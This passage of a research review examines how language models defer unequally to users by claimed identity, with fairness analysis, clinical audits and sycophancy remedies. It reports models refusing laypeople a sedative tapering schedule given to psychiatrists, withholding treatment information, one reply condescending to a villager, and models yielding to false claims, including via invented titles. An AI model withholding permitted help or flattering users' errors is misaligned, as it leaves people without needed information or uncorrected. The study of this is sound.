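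A simpler explanation is that the differences contained the endorsed letter itself. They came from the last token before the model's reply, at a layer where the endorsed letter had already overtaken the correct one. If the physician endorsed B on a question, adding that question's difference would push the model towards B. Averaging over questions with different endorsed letters would cancel out this effect. Kumar and Chopra took most of their directions from the words of the endorsement, which may be why their averages worked.

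### Comparing two kinds of user

These methods can show that two cues affect a model differently even when their yield rates are similar. In Qwen3.5, the user's effect was 85% as large as the source's, but the removal results suggest that one remedy would not work for both. A developer who trained the model to resist users' false claims could leave it almost as vulnerable as before to false claims from sources.

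The same test could compare physicians with laypeople, though no published experiment appears to have done so. A researcher would build a direction for each title, remove each one from both sets of prompts, and remeasure the yield rate for every claim. If removing the physician direction closed the gap on most claims but not on those about drug doses, the remaining gap would need another explanation. As in any deference experiment, the trials would need correct claims as well as wrong ones. Kumar and Chopra did not check whether their altered models still benefited from correct sources.

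An internal difference does not show that users receive different answers. Fuentes and Mueller found that stating a user's race or gender shifted the activations along the expertise direction but hardly changed the reading level of the replies. Reading level is a narrow measure, so the replies may have differed in other ways. The pattern varied between models. Gemma-2-2B's scores were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma-2-9B's were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. An auditor could treat the internal difference as a reason to test more tasks, but would still need yield rates to know whether anyone gets worse answers. For closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, outside auditors can usually measure only the replies.

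## What unequal deference means for fairness and safety

Deference helps users when they are right and harms them when they are wrong. If a model yields readily to one group and resists another, it leaves the first group's mistakes uncorrected and dismisses the second group's valid corrections. A gap in yield rates therefore does not show which group gets worse answers.

### Who is worse served

In an invented example, physicians and laypeople each dispute 1,000 of a model's answers. Every question has two possible answers, so the user is right whenever the model's first answer was wrong. Physicians are right in 90% of their disputes and laypeople in 60%.

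| | Physicians | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Right claims the model accepts | 855 of 900 (95%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Right claims it dismisses | 45 | 120 |
| Wrong claims it accepts | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Wrong claims it rejects | 70 | 340 |
| Final answer is right | 92.5% | 82% |

The model accepts more wrong claims from laypeople than from physicians (60 against 30) because laypeople make four times as many. It also dismisses more of laypeople's correct claims (120 against 45). An audit that used only wrong claims would make physicians look worse off, because the model accepts a wrong claim from a physician twice as often as one from a layperson.

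Final accuracy is also higher for physicians, but most of that accuracy comes from the physicians themselves. A model that always agreed with the user would be right in 90% of physicians' cases and 60% of laypeople's. Compared with that baseline, the model's own judgment adds 2.5 percentage points for physicians and 22 for laypeople.

A deference experiment can measure how often a model accepts each group's claims, but not how accurate its final answers are in real use, because the researcher decides how many claims are wrong. To find out which group is served worse, an auditor also needs to know how often real users in each group are right when they dispute an answer.

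### Fairness standards and where they conflict

Under a standard of equal error rates, a model should be equally likely to accept a wrong claim, and equally likely to dismiss a right one, whoever makes it. If the model in the example treated physicians as it treats laypeople, its final answers to physicians would be right in 80.5% of cases instead of 92.5%, while laypeople would stay at 82%. This would also nearly satisfy a standard of equal final accuracy, but only by making the answers to physicians worse. Treating laypeople like physicians would raise their accuracy to 85%, but the model would endorse 120 of their false claims instead of 60.

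Which rates suit a group depends on how much worse it is to endorse a false claim than to dismiss a correct one. With the physicians' rates, laypeople would get 60 more false endorsements and 90 fewer wrongful dismissals, so their own stricter rates are better for them if a false endorsement does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrongful dismissal. With the stricter rates, physicians would get 15 fewer false endorsements and 135 more wrongful dismissals, so those rates are better for them only if a false endorsement does more than nine times as much harm. If it does between 1.5 and nine times as much harm, each group does best with its own rates.

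Equal error rates also make the model's agreement less reliable for the group that is right less often. The odds that an accepted claim is right equal the odds that the user is right, multiplied by the acceptance rate for right claims and divided by the rate for wrong ones. If the model applied the laypeople's rates to everyone, these odds would be 9 × 80/15 = 48 for physicians and 1.5 × 80/15 = 8 for laypeople. About 98% of the claims it accepted from physicians would be right, compared with 89% of those it accepted from laypeople.

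Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general result of this kind for probability scores. They considered three conditions: a given score corresponds to the same probability in every group, true cases have the same average score in every group, and false cases do too. All three can hold only if the groups have the same share of true cases or prediction is perfect. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states a version for yes-or-no decisions, which are closer to accepting or rejecting a claim.

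The result grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to predict reoffending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* says that in 2016 the news site ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to have high risk scores. The tool failed that standard of fairness but met the one used by the other side, since Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

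Philosophers still disagree about which standard of fairness matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden thinks fairness requires only that a score mean the same thing for each group. Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably reducing accuracy for others. Their standard seems better for judging final accuracy, because it does not count worse answers for physicians as an improvement in fairness.

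Warranted deference concerns how much weight a claim gets, whatever the outcome. In the example, the odds of being right are 9 to 1 for a physician and 1.5 to 1 for a layperson. By Bayes' rule, the physician's title can therefore justify multiplying the odds that a claim is right by up to 6. The model's odds of accepting a claim are 2.4 times as high for physicians as for laypeople when the claim is wrong, and 4.75 times as high when it is right. Test makers would call both differences large, but they are roughly within what the physicians' reliability warrants. A model can thus satisfy warranted deference while failing the other two standards.

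### Whether a title should count

Whether antibiotics cure influenza does not depend on who is asking. A physician who knows something the model does not can usually give a reason, and the model can assess that reason more easily than it can verify the physician's title. Treating people alike despite real differences can also be fair in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, which scans everyone's bags even though some passengers pose less risk than others.

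However, judging users by their reasons does not guarantee equal treatment. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small models a note containing evidence against their wrong answers. The evidence was the same in both versions of the note, but the models corrected themselves 7 to 15 percentage points less often when it was presented as the user's own view, beginning "I think", than when the note began "Here is a reference note".

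Ignoring titles also has a downside. In the example, it lowered physicians' accuracy by 12 points, and some of the resulting harm would fall on their patients. People often leave their reasons out of a short message, and a clinician may have examined a patient whom the message describes in only a sentence or two.

A reasonable compromise is to let a user's title matter when the model is unsure and hardly at all when the facts are settled. If the model gives a claim a 0.1% chance of being true, a title that multiplies the odds by 6 raises that to only 0.6%. Many deference experiments use claims that the model can recognise as false, and a physician's title should rarely change the model's answers about those claims.

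A similar standard applies to how people treat each other. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes the injustice of giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Fricker's remedy is to match a speaker's credibility to the evidence that they are telling the truth. Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, objects that a listener can do this and still treat the speaker unjustly. In Lackey's example, male scientists judge their female colleagues' reliability correctly but overrate their own, so they never accept what the women report. A model could make a similar mistake by weighing users' claims correctly but giving too much weight to its own first answer.

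### Relevant expertise and other identities

Warranted deference does not by itself rule out using race or gender as evidence. Suppose one ethnic group has had better schooling than another, and its members are right about some subject 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the other. Bayes' rule would then justify giving a claim odds about 1.6 times as high when it comes from the first group as when it comes from the second.

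There are still good reasons not to do this. Medical training gives people medical knowledge, while race and gender are at most correlated with it. The correlation is also little help in judging a particular person once the model knows their job or has seen their reasoning. And the model would wrongly dismiss correct claims from people whose group already had worse schooling, which would reinforce an earlier injustice, the kind of harm that concerns Lazar and Stone.

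Giving someone extra credibility can also wrong them. Lackey argues that treating a Black man as an expert on drugs simply because he is Black wrongs him as much as assuming that he knows nothing about Shakespeare. If a model defers more to a group on one subject, it may be applying a stereotype about that group.

Accent and fluency are especially poor evidence of what a user knows. A physician who trained abroad may write imperfect English and still know more about influenza than most native speakers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research in which native English speakers perceived non-native speakers as less intelligent and less trustworthy, regardless of their social status. Models could learn this bias from their training text.

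Education is a harder case, because schooling does give people knowledge. But even if a group is less reliable, that only justifies giving its claims less weight. It doesn't justify giving its members worse information. In one refusal that Poole-Dayan and colleagues recorded, the user had made no claim for the model to doubt, yet Claude said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

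### Advice to clinicians and patients

Some differences in treatment are reasonable. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) presented 19 mental health cases to 41 models in the words of a clinician, a caregiver and the patient. Across 35,055 replies, the models advised consulting a professional 95% of the time when a patient or caregiver was asking and 66% when a clinician was. All 41 models showed this gap, but its size varied greatly. Claude Opus 4.5 gave this advice in 86% of replies to patients and 18% of replies to clinicians, compared with 94% and 93% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

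This is not deference, because nobody had made a claim. It seems sensible, since a clinician is already a professional and doesn't need the reminder. The exact rates are uncertain because human coders agreed only 77% of the time on whether a reply contained such advice.

Other differences in the same audit are harder to defend. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder.

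| Question | Clinician | Caregiver | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are there any medications you would recommend?" | 91% | 83% | 79% |
| "What would you recommend?" | 92% | 36% | 18% |

*Share of replies recommending lisdexamfetamine*

The models would tell patients about the drug if asked about medication but seldom mentioned it otherwise, so a patient who did not know the drug existed would usually not hear of it. The models' ratings of the drug do not explain this. Twenty of the models that never volunteered it to patients also rated treatments from −3 to 3, and on average they rated it about as highly for patients as for clinicians.

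Differences in wording may explain part of the gap. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, while the patient's version named it in only seven and described symptoms in the rest. When the diagnosis is uncertain, there is good reason not to suggest a stimulant unprompted, because stimulants carry significant risks for people with some other eating disorders.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) makes a stronger case that models withhold too much. One request came from a patient with ten days of a sedative left, whose psychiatrist had retired and whose family doctor would not prescribe it. Stopping this drug suddenly can cause seizures. In all five replies, Claude Opus warned of the danger and suggested ways to find a prescriber, but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, it gave a schedule every time.

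In the pairs of requests that Gringras examined in detail, five models included important steps less often for laypeople than for physicians when those steps conflicted with typical safety training, by 13.1 percentage points. There was no significant difference for the other steps. But the two versions of each request differed in style and clinical detail, so the physician's title may not be the main cause. The measured gap in harmful omissions also depended on the judge. On a scale from 0 to 4, it averaged 0.38 in the main evaluation but 0.22 in an independent judge's scores, where the gap for Claude Opus was only 0.06.

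Flathers and colleagues discuss giving clinicians the information and referring everyone else to a professional. They point out that this requires either tools that have information about who is asking or models that infer this from the text. Such inference is easy to exploit and could disadvantage people who do not write like clinicians. They prefer giving everyone cautious information, with regular audits.

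### Unverified titles, experts' errors and averages

Anyone can claim to be a physician. Suppose half of the users who do so in the earlier example are laypeople who are right 60% of the time. Users who claim the title are then right 75% of the time, which justifies at most doubling the odds that a claim is correct. The model's odds of accepting a claim rise by a factor of at least 2.4, so deference that was warranted for real physicians becomes excessive.

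The true figure could be worse. People who want a model to confirm something false or relax a restriction have the most to gain from inventing a title, so their claims are probably less reliable than an ordinary layperson's. A hospital system that checks its users' credentials could reasonably give those credentials more weight than a public chatbot does.

Experts' mistakes can also harm other people. A layperson who is wrong about a drug dose mainly endangers one household, while a physician may prescribe that dose to many patients. If a model agrees with the physician because of their title, it provides no independent check. In the earlier example, the stricter rates became better for physicians once a false endorsement did more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful dismissal. For claims about drug doses, the ratio could easily be higher than that, because a physician who is right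 will often go ahead despite the model's objection.

An average score can hide unequal deference. If physicians make 5% of the false claims, and the model accepts 30% of theirs and 15% of everyone else's, its overall yield rate is 15.75%. Suppose an update raises the rate for physicians to 45% but lowers it for everyone else to 12%. The overall rate falls to 13.65%, so a benchmark that reports only the overall rate would show an improvement.

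### Do users come to harm?

A model's concession matters only if it affects what people believe or do. *Pushback in a Haystack* tested this by having 300 speakers of English, German and Chinese rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutations, not hints or qualifications, reliably moved beliefs towards the truth. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that first affirmed the statement and then questioned it indirectly had a significant effect.

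After explicit refutation, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback. One likely reason for these low rates is that the replies averaged almost 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback. Models seem to use softer wording with professors. If professors read these replies as the participants did, that wording would leave more of their mistakes uncorrected, though professors may also be better at understanding hints.

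*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) found that sycophancy also affects what people do. In the study, 24 novices fixed faulty machine learning programs with two chatbots, one designed to affirm their misconceptions and one that corrected them. Participants corrected fewer of their misconceptions and performed worse with the affirming chatbot, but 71% noticed no difference between the two. Users who cannot detect sycophancy in their own conversations are even less likely to discover that a model treats other people differently.

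A larger experiment suggests that ordinary sycophancy does less damage than many researchers expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The standard chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still moved people away from their initial leanings, narrowing the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

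These two experiments are compatible because they make different comparisons. Bo and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with a corrective one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with none. When they made their chatbot more sycophantic, its moderating effect largely disappeared, and the results no longer differed significantly from those without a chatbot. A group that gets more deference may therefore be no worse off than without AI, but still miss out on benefits that other groups receive.

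Neither experiment varied the user's identity, and most of the decisions did not involve a user insisting on a false claim. The average result is therefore little evidence that a model would correct a physician who asks it to confirm the wrong dose.

### What remedies do to both kinds of error

A developer can lower the yield rate by making a model stubborn, so a remedy has to be judged by how it affects right claims as well as wrong ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for the balance. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability *a*. When challenged, it abandons a right answer with probability *k* and corrects a wrong one with probability *c*. The change in accuracy is

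(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

so challenges help if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). With long replies, Qwen3-4B had a *c* of 43.2% and a *k* of 13.6%, which puts the break-even point at 76%. Its first answers were right 66% of the time, and challenges raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. The same rates would have lowered its accuracy on questions it answered correctly 85% of the time. If *c* and *k* differ between physicians and laypeople, so does the break-even point.

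The table compares several remedies. Its last column gives the rate at which models correct wrong answers. Lee measured this after a bare challenge, while Ma and colleagues measured it after showing the models evidence.

| Remedy | Abandons right answers | Corrects wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Altering activations, Qwen3-4B (Lee) | 6.1% to 0% | 13.8% to 1.5% |
| Training to resist pressure, Llama 3.1 8B (Ma and colleagues) | Down 32.9 points | Down 53.7 points |
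| Training to resist pressure and accept evidence, same model (Ma and colleagues) | Down 26.4 points | Up 0.9 points |
| Longer replies, Qwen3-4B (Lee) | 8.4% to 13.6% | 12.3% to 43.2% |
| Verified answer in the prompt, after a challenge (Ping and colleagues) | 7.8% to 6.3% | Not tested |

The first two remedies mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. The results for Llama come from a fact-checking dataset, and the damage was smaller or absent on some other datasets. Training for both goals at once worked better, but each of the four models still failed to improve on both goals on at least one of the four datasets.

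Other evidence supports this. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a user hesitantly suggested the right answer to questions that models had got wrong. Models given ordinary training against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. Three models trained with the paper's own method, which trains the model's reasoning, accepted 65% to 80%.

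A released model may also defer rarely because it is stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* used questions that came with a suggested answer, which was wrong half the time and right half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was harder to mislead but also harder to correct. System prompts that warned models against deferring to users also made them use reliable sources less. Telling models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference, which suggests that a wish to please the user is not the main cause of deference.

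Letting a model write more before it commits to an answer looks more promising. In Lee's tests, this led to many more corrections and a smaller rise in abandoned right answers, though the models were small. *Pushback in a Haystack* had models begin their replies with "Wait a minute", which made them challenge false statements more often, but they sometimes challenged true ones too.

Grounding a model in a verified answer makes it yield to false claims less often, but it still sometimes yields. Ping and colleagues found that grounding reduced yielding from 3.7% to 1.3% when the claim came in the first message, a larger improvement than after a challenge. The effect after a challenge varied between models, with yielding falling from 16.7% to 12.0% in DeepSeek but only from 9.8% to 9.2% in Qwen2.5. The users in this experiment were always wrong. If the verified answer were outdated, grounding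 could make a model dismiss a user who had noticed the mistake. Kumar and Chopra's experiments with notes from a "verified source" show how much such text can influence a model.

Developers could also remove the user's title before the message reaches the model. This would prevent unequal deference to the title itself, but it would discard useful evidence and leave other clues to the user's background, such as vocabulary and fluency. A less drastic option is for the model to recheck a claim when the user has a relevant title, then accept or reject the claim based on the result.

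None of these studies shows whether a remedy narrows the gap between users. Ping and colleagues varied both the user's role and grounding, but they published only separate estimates of the two effects. Their data could show whether a verified answer protects physicians as well as it protects laypeople.
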